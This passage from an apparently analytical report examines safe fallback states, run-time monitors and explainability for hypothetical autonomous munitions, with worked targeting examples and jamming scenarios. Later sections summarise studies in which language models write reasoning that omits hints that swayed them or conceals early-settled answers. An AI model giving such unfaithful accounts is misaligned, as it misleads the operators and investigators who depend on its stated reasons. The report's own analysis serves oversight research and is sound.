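| The assumption of 90 per cent | 18 | 2 | 49 | 67 |
| Lee and colleagues, best result | 17 | 3 | 49 | 66 |
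| Lee and colleagues, worst result | 11 | 9 | 49 | 60 |
| Rozumnyi and colleagues, best result | 10 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

Reducing false alarms means missing more unfamiliar objects. A missed object is attacked only if it also scores above 0.90 and passes the other checks. When a false alarm triggers the fallback, version A sends the operator an unnecessary question, while version B does not attack what may have been a lawful target.

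The proportion of needless fallbacks also rises when unfamiliar objects are rare. If only 2 in 1,000 encounters involved an unfamiliar object, the original detector would catch 1.8 of them on average and raise 49.9 false alarms, so about 97 per cent of the fallbacks would be needless. A commander who sees such figures may want to switch the detector off, even though it still catches nine unfamiliar objects in ten.

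### Candidate safe states

CNA's list of questions includes several responses to a loss of command and control. They are also candidates for the other triggers.

| Response | When it may be least harmful | When it may do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the last order | A person has just checked the target | Civilians have since arrived |
| Hold course or loiter | The interruption is short and the ground below is empty | Fuel is low, or the enemy can shoot the craft down over a town |
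| Return to base | The craft has enough fuel and a clear route | It is damaged and still carries a live warhead |
| Call for instructions, if necessary on an insecure channel | Somebody can answer in time | The call reveals its position or lets an enemy send false orders |
| Self-destruct | Nobody is below and capture would reveal secrets | Fragments fall on people |
| Refrain from any new attack | The weapon is not protecting anyone | People depend on it for their defence |

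Stumborg and colleagues divide the last response into several degrees. The weapon might be barred from attacking targets or groups that an authorised operator has not selected, or from making any targeting decision. They also ask whether the system can follow "the original human intent" when it selects targets. That would be hard to test, because the software has only the orders people gave to express their intent. An aircraft that refrains from attack also needs somewhere to go, so designers have to specify its movement too.

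#### A munition over a town

Suppose the munition is over the centre of a town after 38 minutes, with two minutes of fuel left, enough to fly another 4 km. Its base is 16 km away, so it would come down 12 km short if it tried to return. If it loitered, it would fall on a street with a live warhead. If it self-destructed, it would scatter fragments over the houses. If it continued its last order, it might attack a radar parked between apartment buildings.

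The least harmful choice is probably to disarm the warhead and come down in an empty field 3 km away, an option that CNA's list does not include. The flight takes 90 seconds, so the munition must set off within 30 seconds. If it first spends a minute calling for instructions, it can no longer reach the field. Designers therefore have to calculate the latest moment when the munition can still reach each safe state, and program it to start the fallback before then.

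#### A ship's gun under attack

Suppose a ship's automatic gun is firing at a missile that is 6 km away and, at 300 metres a second, will arrive in 20 seconds. An unusual radar echo triggers the detector for unfamiliar inputs, and the gun stops. Stopping would protect a friendly helicopter if the echo came from one, but the missile may kill the ship's crew. Continuing to fire in the direction of the missile, with a sailor ready to stop the gun, may be the least harmful option. Near a civilian airport with no attack under way, the gun should stop.

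A fail-safe system stops working and enters a harmless state when something fails, as a railway signal does when it turns red. A fail-operational system keeps working despite the failure. The munition should be fail-safe, because civilians are usually safer when it attacks nothing. The gun needs to be fail-operational while it is protecting people.

Fail-operational designs usually need backup components, so CNA's questions cover redundant critical systems and sensors that detect damage and switch to a backup. However, a second copy of the same software may fail in the same way. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a control system for critical engineering work, notes that the main concern about common-cause failures in nuclear plants is software faults shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. For example, the gun's backup could track objects by speed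 and direction alone, without the recogniser that the echo confused.

#### The comparison with automated cars

In automated driving, the minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not continue its trip. CNA uses a similar term, "minimal risk operating condition", for what a system should do if a transfer of control fails or no operator is available.

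Stopping is usually reasonable for a car on a hard shoulder, but not on a railway crossing. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a weapon, unlike most cars, may have an enemy who benefits when it stops. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), work on checking a car's actions as it drives has focused mainly on collisions, road boundaries and local manoeuvres. The framework adds checks on whether a command would still let the vehicle avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. The munition over the town needed a similar check on its fuel and the ground it could still reach.

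### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance can enforce such limits without proof that all of the complex software is correct. A simple monitor watches the system while it operates and replaces or modifies unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the complex controller was a person. A student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

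*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that the US Air Force's system had been credited with saving 13 pilots by 2023. The system uses no machine learning and always responds with the same simple manoeuvre. It acts only after a human pilot would have acted, which keeps needless interventions low.

The Simplex architecture applies this idea to software. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. They isolated the trusted and untrusted parts from each other on one computer, so that a failure or cyberattack in the part running the neural network would not disable the monitor. Tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover supported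 the use of the fallback.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller does not have to do everything the complex one does. The munition's safe controller could keep the warhead disarmed and fly to an empty field without needing to recognise radars.

#### Switching in time

The monitor has to act before the system breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that the rules allow from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not safe because the car can no longer stop in time.

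The munition faces the same problem at the edge of its search area. For a level turn, the radius is

*r = v² / (g tan φ)*

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* is the angle of bank. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres a second, and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 196 m. If the munition flies straight at the boundary, it must start turning about 200 m before it. With a possible position error of 100 m, the monitor should switch at an estimated 300 m, and earlier still in a tailwind.

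For more complicated aircraft, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during flight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, did this on a modified F-16. Their software checks whether the manoeuvre would keep the aircraft within its limits and bring it back to a known safe condition. As the margin shrinks, it gradually blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

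*u = (1 − λ) u(pilot) + λ u(backup)*

The pilot has full control when *λ* is 0, and the backup does when it is 1. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the software kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, height and area, even when the pilot tried to break them.

Blending suits steering, but a weapon cannot carry out half an attack. For the decision to strike, the monitor has to permit or block.

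#### What a simple monitor cannot check

A monitor can check the munition's clock, fuel, link, search area and distance to listed sites by comparing measurements with limits. It cannot tell an air-defence radar from a weather radar this way. If engineers had a simple, verified program that could tell them apart, they would not need the neural network. They can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs to the monitor, but the detector would make errors of its own. Nesti and colleagues mention such detectors as a possible addition but leave them for future work.

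Even the measurable limits depend on assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the mathematical model behind it. They also say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. For example, a munition with a poor recogniser could stay within its search area and still attack the wrong vehicles.

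Designers also need a rule for returning to normal operation. If the link keeps failing and recovering, the munition could switch between its safe state and normal operation every few seconds. One remedy is to require a steady link for, say, ten seconds before the munition leaves its safe state. CNA also asks whether the operator can verify that control has been re-established. It would be prudent to require a person to authorise further attacks as well, since a restored signal does not show that the old order is still valid.

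### A precedent with numbers

Governments have already agreed on numerical limits for one kind of weapon that has to become harmless by itself. The limits are in *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, which is part of the convention under which the UN talks on autonomous weapons are held. It entered into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' treaty status page, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

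The protocol applies to mines on land. For anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets deliver from a distance, it requires two mechanisms:

- A self-destruction mechanism must destroy the mine automatically. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- A self-deactivation feature must make the mine inoperable by exhausting an essential component, such as a battery. Together with self-destruction, it must leave no more than one activated mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

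If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days, and up to 10 could still work after 120 days. If self-destruction fails in exactly 10 per cent of cases and the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail in at most 1 per cent of cases to stay within the 120-day limit, because 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 10 mines in 10,000. This calculation does not hold if a single fault can disable both mechanisms.

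The battery is a useful model because it doesn't depend on a radio signal or a correct decision by software. Designers of the munition could make its fuse depend on power that drains within an hour of launch. If the monitor failed and the munition crashed without exploding, the fuse would soon stop working, although the explosive would remain dangerous.

People can replace the mechanisms in some cases. An army that places anti-personnel mines by hand does not need them to self-destruct if it fences and marks the area, monitors it with military personnel and clears the mines before leaving. This is similar to having a human approve each attack, but the protocol requires measures that effectively exclude civilians as well as a human presence.

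Reaching agreement required compromises. States could postpone compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already produced. For remotely delivered mines other than anti-personnel mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or neutralisation, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible". The numerical limits concern the passage of time, which is the easiest trigger to detect. A similar rule for autonomous weapons could specify how many may remain armed an hour after their mission ends. A limit on how often they fail to recognise unfamiliar surroundings would be much harder to write, because governments would first have to agree on what a test for this should include.

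### Jamming and the pressure to continue

An enemy who knows the fallback can exploit it. If the munition returns to base whenever it loses its link, an enemy can stop the attack with a cheap jammer. If it loiters, the enemy can keep jamming the link until the munition runs out of fuel. An enemy could also attach unusual objects to a radar so that the software classifies the radar as unfamiliar and does not attack.

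Suppose jamming cuts the link on 60 of 100 flights before the operator can approve an attack. Version A can attack on at most the other 40, while version B could attack on all 100. A commander who is losing soldiers to the radars' missiles has an obvious reason to prefer version B, or to ask engineers to let version A continue without approval.

Forces in Ukraine have responded to jamming in ways that preserve some human control. Both sides have used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect. The operator can see the target until impact, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. With other drones, the pilot picks a target and software keeps steering towards it if the link fails. A person still chooses the target but cannot call off the attack once the link is lost. If a drone instead searches for a new target after losing its link, no person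 chooses that target or can call off the attack.

The Department of Defense requires enough testing to be confident that weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A designer could achieve this with a better communications link or with more autonomy. The directive requires a weapon to end an engagement or obtain operator input when it cannot stay within its limits, so a jammed weapon does not always have to stop.

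One compromise is to let an approval remain valid for a short time. If the operator approves an attack and the link fails five seconds later, version A could complete it within, for example, 15 seconds, provided the object has not changed and all checks still pass. After that it would need a new approval. The staff could set a shorter period near a busy road than in open desert. An enemy who jams the link before the operator approves would still prevent the attack, and a military that wants to keep the approval step has to accept this.

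### A link lost after 25 minutes

On another hypothetical flight, both versions of the munition lose their link exactly 25 minutes after launch, before either has begun an attack. Each has 15 minutes of fuel left and is 16 km, or eight minutes' flight, from a recovery field.

| Time after launch | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 min 0 s | The link fails | The link fails |
| 25 min 3 s | It blocks new attacks and circles over open ground | It records the loss and continues searching |
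| 29 min | It finds a radar with a score of 0.94, 640 m from the nearest listed site, and holds its fire | It finds the same radar and attacks |
| 31 min | It leaves for the recovery field | It has destroyed itself in the attack |
| 39 min | It lands disarmed, with one minute of fuel | No further action |

Version A runs out of instructions when it loses the link, because it cannot get the approval it needs. It waits as long as its fuel allows, keeping one minute in reserve. If the link returns after 28 minutes and stays steady, the munition can report its position and fuel to the operator, who must have time to understand the situation before approving anything. If the link does not return, the radar survives and may shoot down a friendly aircraft.

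Version B needs no approval, so it can still follow its time limit, search area and target rules. But it can no longer receive updates or an order to stop. If the staff add a new clinic beside the radar to the protected-site list after 27 minutes, they cannot send the update, and version B attacks two minutes later using the old list.

Its designers could make the loss of updates alone trigger a safe state, for example by forbidding attacks once the site list is more than three minutes old. Version B would then have held its fire at 29 minutes, but an enemy could have stopped its attacks by jamming it for three minutes. A longer limit would make the weapon harder to stop this way but give civilians more time to move into danger. The commander and legal adviser have to choose the limit before launch, when they may know little about how quickly people are moving through the area.

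If version B finds no target, it also needs a safe state for the end of its flight. It could disarm after 37 minutes and use the remaining fuel to reach an empty field. If jamming also affects satellite navigation, version B may have to stop searching earlier, because it can no longer show that it is inside the permitted area.

### Testing the fallback

Testers can cut the link, supply an expired order or move a protected site, and then check whether the munition enters the right safe state in time. They should record a failure if the munition starts a fallback it cannot complete, for example because it has too little fuel to reach the field. They also need to count needless fallbacks, since a munition that never attacks would otherwise pass.

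If the munition fails in none of *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 300 trials, this upper bound is about 1 per cent. If 1,000 munitions later lost their links in similar conditions, about 10 would fail at that rate. The true rate could be much lower, but the trials alone would not show it.

Stricter limits quickly become impractical to prove by testing alone. Demonstrating the mine protocol's limit of one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take 2,995 trials without a failure. Commercial aviation accepts a catastrophic failure only if it is extremely improbable, which Hobbs and colleagues put at one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. This is a strong reason to keep the monitor simple enough for engineers to verify by mathematical analysis as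 well as flight tests. By the same formula, the 14 successful F-16 scenarios would leave an upper bound of about 19 per cent on the failure rate if they were independent random trials, so the case for that system also depends on mathematical analysis.

The 300 trials must also be independent and representative. Flying identical munitions with the same software along the same route 300 times mostly repeats one test, since a software fault would affect every copy. Testers should vary the weather, terrain, fuel, type of jamming and moment of failure. Dividing 300 trials evenly among the five triggers and five phases of flight leaves only 12 for each of the 25 combinations. Even if a combination has no failures in 12 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 22 per cent. A munition could therefore look reliable overall but have a serious fault that appears only when the link fails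 during a dive.

Unfamiliar inputs need a separate test using objects the developers have not seen. If a detector catches 270 of 300 such objects, its measured catch rate is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. The margin covers only sampling error from drawing those 300 objects from a larger collection. If the collection contains no weather radars, the test does not measure how the detector will respond to one.

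## Explanation to operators and commanders

When the munition proposes an attack, or holds its fire pending instructions, a person has to decide how to respond, often within seconds. The decision record shows what the software calculated, but the person also needs to know why it produced that result.

### Who needs an explanation, and for which decision

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) ties explanations to their audience and to how that audience will use them. Designers of a weapon must therefore decide who receives an explanation, when, and which decision it supports. The operator of version A receives one while the munition is in flight and must approve or reject a single attack. The commander needs one hours or days earlier, to decide whether to send the munition into the area and with what limits. An investigator may have months to establish what went wrong and who is responsible.

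The operator has the least time to read an explanation. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide on AI recommendations that they must answer for but cannot fully audit. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the US admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March that people will always make the final decisions but that AI can turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) asks how much detail an operator needs for the action they must take in the time available. For a 20-second decision, the answer is probably two or three short lines.

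Other people need explanations too. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019) lists six kinds of recipient: a system's creators, its operators, the people who act on its output, the people those actions affect, the people whose data trained it, and examiners such as auditors. It proposes a single package of information that each recipient can draw on as needed. One layer links the explanation to the model's internal states, and another justifies the result in terms people understand. With version A, the people affected include any family sheltering beside the radar, who would receive an explanation only afterwards, if at all.

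### What an explanation can contain

The examples in this table are for version A, and the test result in the last row is invented.

| Content | Example | Operator, in seconds | Commander, before the mission | Investigator, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status report | "Link working, 26 minutes of fuel" | Shows whether there is time to wait | Little use | Confirms the conditions |
| Confidence figure | "Air-defence radar, 0.93" | Helps only if the operator knows how often such scores are right | Helps to set the threshold, if test results come with it | Allows comparison with similar cases |
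| Reason | "Pulse pattern matches a known radar" | Can check one or two factors | Many reasons together show what the software relies on | Can test it by replay |
| Counterfactual | "It would not have been proposed if it were over 120 m closer to the hospital" | Shows how narrow the margin was | Helps to choose limits | Can test it by replay |
| General behaviour | "Scored 3 of 100 weather radars above 0.90" | Must learn this in training | The most useful item | Shows whether the commander had a warning |

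A status report or confidence figure explains very little by itself because it doesn't give a reason for the system's decision. A reason and a counterfactual are about as much as an operator can use in flight. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) argues that explanations from drones must be immediately clear and should cover why a system chose one action and not another. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey of AI for US defence and intelligence, warns that users may not understand an overly complicated explanation.

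The commander has to predict what the munition will do in situations nobody has seen yet. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), the explainable AI programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to explain a system's individual decisions and to show users its overall strengths and weaknesses and how it would behave in future. Salmanowitz describes how weapon operators could run a system in simulation, study its explanations, and then decide which tasks to delegate to it. A commander who learned this way that the munition confuses weather radars with military ones could keep it away from airports.

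### Traces of explicit rules

The munition's explicit limits work like the first AI programs, which reasoned with symbols and logic in steps that people could follow. A rule trace lists each check with its inputs and result, for example "distance to site 7: 620 m, minimum 500 m, passed". The recorded reason cannot be wrong, provided the program writes the trace from the same values it compares.

A trace can still mislead. Its first line might read "target identified: yes" without showing that this came from a neural network and is less certain than the distance. The trace will also omit any clinic missing from the site list. An operator who sees a column of passed checks may assume that they covered everything important.

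### Explaining a learned score

Feature attribution divides the credit for a result among the inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each changes the score, and averages over the possible orders. Suppose the recogniser uses only a signal's pulse pattern and frequency. It gives a score of 0.20 with neither, 0.60 with the pulse pattern alone, 0.50 with the frequency alone and 0.93 with both. The pulse pattern's share is

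*½ [(0.60 − 0.20) + (0.93 − 0.50)] = 0.415*

and the frequency's share is 0.315. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.93.

These shares depend on what "with neither" means. A radio signal always has some frequency, so the software must substitute another value, perhaps an average from the training data or one typical of civilian radars. Different substitutes can give different shares. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. The paper also cites a proof that no method can meet all of a small set of reasonable criteria, and evidence that people can manipulate attributions almost at will while hardly changing the prediction.

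An explanation can even get the direction of an effect wrong. LIME explains a single decision by fitting a simple model around it. During the work for *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the researchers found that the obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed every explanation, so that factors that raised the score appeared to lower it. They now check for this error by testing on a model whose behaviour they already know, and anyone installing explanation software in a weapon could do the same.

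A saliency map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, says that a faithful map should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. It describes earlier checks in which some methods' maps were insensitive to the model's parameters. Such a map might highlight a vehicle's antenna only because it stands out in the picture, and the operator would see a sensible reason unrelated to the network's calculation.

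A counterfactual identifies a small change that would have produced a different result. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define it as

*x′ = arg min d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)*

where *x* is the original input, *f* is the model and *d* measures the distance between two inputs. For the 500 m rule, the answer is exact. For an image, the smallest change may be a scatter of pixels that no operator could interpret. There may also be several different changes that reverse the result, and a screen that shows one of them hides the rest.

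Example-based explanation shows the operator the training examples that the network treats as most similar to the new object. People can compare pictures quickly, so this suits decisions made under time pressure. But if the training data contain no weather radars, the nearest examples to a weather radar will all be something else, quite possibly air-defence radars. The screen should therefore show how close the match is and indicate when no example matches well.

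### Measuring faithfulness

A faithful explanation reports the factors that actually produced the output. Common definitions of explainability do not guarantee this. Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, adopts a definition that requires "details or reasons" that make a system's functioning clear or easy to understand, and a plausible but invented reason could satisfy it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains that a simple model fitted to a complex one shows one way the complex model might work, not how it does work.

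Researchers test faithfulness mainly by changing the input. If they hide the factors an explanation names and the score falls sharply, those factors mattered. This drop is called comprehensiveness. If they keep only those factors and the score barely falls, the factors were enough by themselves. This is called sufficiency.

The two tests can rank explanations differently. Suppose the example has a third input, the camera image, and the score with all three inputs is 0.93. One explanation cites the pulse pattern and another cites the frequency. The pulse pattern alone gives 0.60 and the frequency alone gives 0.50, so the first explanation does better on sufficiency. But removing the pulse pattern lowers the score only to 0.88, while removing the frequency lowers it to 0.70, so the second does better on comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*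 (2026) shows that accepted measures can reverse the ranking of two explanations in this way. A contract that requires "faithful explanations" must therefore specify the measure, or a supplier can choose the one on which its product scores best.

Results for attribution methods are modest. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 internal features of a language model by changing the features directly and measuring the effect. SHAP's estimates of importance correlated with the measured effects at only 0.26 to 0.28, and its estimates of direction did not correlate significantly.

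When testers hide part of an image, for example by covering an antenna with a grey rectangle, the score may fall simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Testers can hide other areas of the same size for comparison, or fill the gap with realistic background.

### Reasoning written by a language model

A language model that recommends targets can also write out its reasoning, and operators may take this text for a record of how the model reached its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists standard ways to check whether it is. Researchers ask for an answer before the reasoning, insert mistakes into the reasoning, paraphrase it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If a serious mistake or filler leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably did not depend on the reasoning it wrote.

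Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, asked 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 such switches, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent between models. A different way of judging the same cases gave an average of 82.6 per cent, so these figures are approximate.

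Models acknowledged a hint about unauthorised access to the answers in 79.4 per cent of cases, but one about a professor's opinion in only 53.9 per cent. If this carries over to military use, a model could recommend a target because a senior officer had said a radar was there, and then give other reasons. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers meant for the user. A military should therefore store the working for investigators, even if operators never have time to read it.

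A model's long reasoning may also contain few steps that affected its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model 50 times from each step of its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one mathematics problem, two steps that looked almost identical both checked for a possible error. The first had no effect, while the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Other language models could not reliably identify the important steps from the text. In a separate test on moral judgements, 58 per cent of responses contained at least one important step, but only 15 per cent did when the prompt included a suggested answer.

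*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of two large models and found that the models often settled on an answer early but kept writing without revealing it. This was most common on easy questions. On difficult ones, the reasoning more often reflected a real change in the answer the model was going to give. An operator may therefore get the least informative reasoning for targets that look obvious, including a civilian object that closely resembles a military one.

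There is better news from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Five predictor models guessed the answers of 18 other models, with and without those models' explanations. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

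*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If accuracy rose from 70 to 78 per cent, for example, the gain would be 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27 per cent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information about how the model decides.

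However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The stated principle sounds reasonable, and a single example would not have shown that the model did not follow it.

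Prompts that make explanations more convincing can make them less faithful. Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own classification of it, then checked whether the classification changed. Larger models succeeded more often. When prompted to identify the key evidence first, the models made edits that matched human judgements of the evidence better but were less likely to change the classification. If a military chose between suppliers by asking officers which explanations looked best, it might buy the less faithful system.

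### Two explanations of one proposal

Suppose version A proposes an attack on an object with a score of 0.93. It is in fact a weather radar on a trailer, with a lorry parked beside it. Nearly all the air-defence radars in the training images also had a lorry next to them, and the network has come to rely on that. In one design, a language model at the ground station receives only the label, the score and the rule checks, and writes:

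*Air-defence radar, 0.93. The pulse pattern and frequency match a known mobile radar. All limits passed.*

In another design, the munition reruns the recogniser with parts of the input hidden and reports what changed the score:

*Air-defence radar, 0.93, mainly because a lorry stands beside a mast. The radio signal matches only partly. With the lorry hidden, the score is 0.58 and there would be no proposal.*

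An operator who reads the first text opens the video, sees a lorry and a mast that seem to confirm the radio evidence, and approves the proposal. An operator who reads the second text knows that phone companies and weather services also park lorries beside masts. With only a weak radio match as evidence, this operator rejects the proposal or tells the munition to circle for another look.

The unfaithful explanation is worse than none because it makes the operator believe that the signal and the image support each other, when the score depends mostly on the image. The faithful one also carries a risk, since a real air-defence radar might escape because of the same doubts. It helps only if operators read it and act on it, although Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes research that found more thoughtful evaluation with such features.

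### Refusals and requests for guidance

A refusal needs an explanation because the operator may be able to override it. Salmanowitz gives an example of what a weapon might report: "target was not engaged because too many civilians were in the immediate area". An operator cannot check this without knowing how many people the software counted, where, and what limit it applied. A more useful message would be:

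*No attack. Target is 430 m from site 7, a hospital. Minimum distance 500 m. Site list last updated at 06:00.*

The operator can now confirm that the hospital is still in use, wait for the radar to move, or ask the commander for a decision.

The message must also distinguish a prohibition from uncertainty or a fault. The operator should look again if the software rejects an object because it resembles nothing in the training data, but looking again with the same camera will not help if that camera has failed. If the screen shows "not permitted" in all these cases, operators learn that the software often blocks attacks for no good reason, and they may then override a refusal that protects a hospital.

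Salmanowitz also suggests that a weapon could attack only if its explanation met certain criteria. This would make faithfulness a safety requirement. In the weather radar example, the first explanation would easily pass such a check and the second would fail.

A request for guidance has to include a question the operator can answer, a deadline that leaves the munition time to reach its safe state, and what will happen without a reply. For the ambiguous order described earlier, it might read:

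*Two radars match "the radar north of the bridge": one at the crossroads, one beside the school. Choose one or neither. No reply by 09:20 means no attack.*

A language model's stated reason for refusing may not be the real one. Suppose one of the models that refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict gives expected civilian deaths as its reason. To check this, testers can rerun the scenario without the civilians, then with the civilians but in a different setting. *Position* (2026) describes a general form of this test, in which testers change the factors that the model called decisive and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

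### Must explainable models be less accurate?

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) states the usual view that more accurate models tend to be harder to explain. Decision trees and short lists of rules are easy to follow but often do worse than deep neural networks on complex tasks. *Algorithmic fog of war* applies this to weapons, arguing that militaries will need less transparent models as they give machines harder tasks in more disorderly places. It still urges states to build in some interpretability, though whether the law requires this is a separate question.

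The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the general rule that models people can understand are less accurate. She argues that developers should build such models from the start for high-stakes decisions, and that with more work these usually match the accuracy of opaque ones. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* points out that this approach avoids the loss of accuracy by using more specialist labour.

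Measurements support both sides to some extent. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, an opaque model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7 per cent of the time, against 90.0 per cent for an interpretable model that adds up one curve per input. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug research tasks in which interpretable models were also slightly less accurate. It also describes a public policy study that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), AI agents searched for new models, and some of these beat existing interpretable models on both measures. But the interpretability scores measured how well AI agents, not people, could interpret the models, and some models did much worse on new interpretability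 tests.

These results come mostly from tables with a limited number of meaningful columns. *Transparent AI* (2025) expects a larger gap where models must find subtle patterns in data with very many dimensions, such as images. For the munition, the rule checks can be fully transparent without any loss. An interpretable model is a reasonable option for the radio signal, because engineers already know measurements that separate many types of radar, such as pulse length and frequency. The camera image is the hardest case. Developers could keep an opaque network for it and add explanations afterwards without affecting its accuracy, but *Improving Explanations* (2026) warns that methods using a simpler stand-in model may be less faithful.

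A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting in version A. Suppose that in the same set of trials an opaque recogniser wrongly proposes 10 civilian radars as targets and an interpretable one wrongly proposes 14. If operators catch 2 of the opaque model's errors and, with better reasons to examine, 8 of the interpretable model's, the opaque model leads to 8 wrongful attacks and the interpretable one to 6. In version B nobody reads the reasons before the strike, so the opaque model leads to 10 wrongful attacks and the interpretable one to 14. The interpretable model would then be safer only if the commander had used it before launch to find out which civilian radars it mistakes for targets, and had kept the munition away from them.

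## Evidence on human review of machine recommendations

The comparison of an opaque and an interpretable recogniser used invented figures for how many errors operators would catch. In experiments, these rates vary widely with the task and the people. Reviewers can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it even when it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives a deadly example of algorithm aversion. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output and shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

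### What an approval step can achieve

Suppose a targeting system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. An operator reviews them all and rejects 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. This prevents 30 wrongful attacks but also rejects 45 sound targets. Of the 925 attacks approved, 70 are wrong, or 7.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without review.

In general, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the operator catches, and *f* the share of right ones that the operator rejects by mistake. The share of approved attacks that are wrong is then

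*e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]*

| Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Attacks approved | Wrong attacks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 30% | 5% | 925 | 70 | 7.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 700 | 70 | 10.0% |
| 80% | 5% | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |

An operator who rejects 30 per cent of recommendations, correct and incorrect alike, prevents 30 of every 100 wrongful attacks the system recommends, but the attacks that go ahead are wrong as often as before. An experiment therefore has to measure how often operators reject incorrect recommendations and how often they reject correct ones, and few experiments measure both.

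More accurate software makes the operator's job harder in one respect, because a larger share of the operator's rejections are mistakes. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the same operator stops 3 wrongful attacks and rejects about 50 sound targets, so some 94 per cent of the rejections are mistakes. An operator who later learned the outcomes might reasonably stop rejecting anything.

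### Experiments with military personnel

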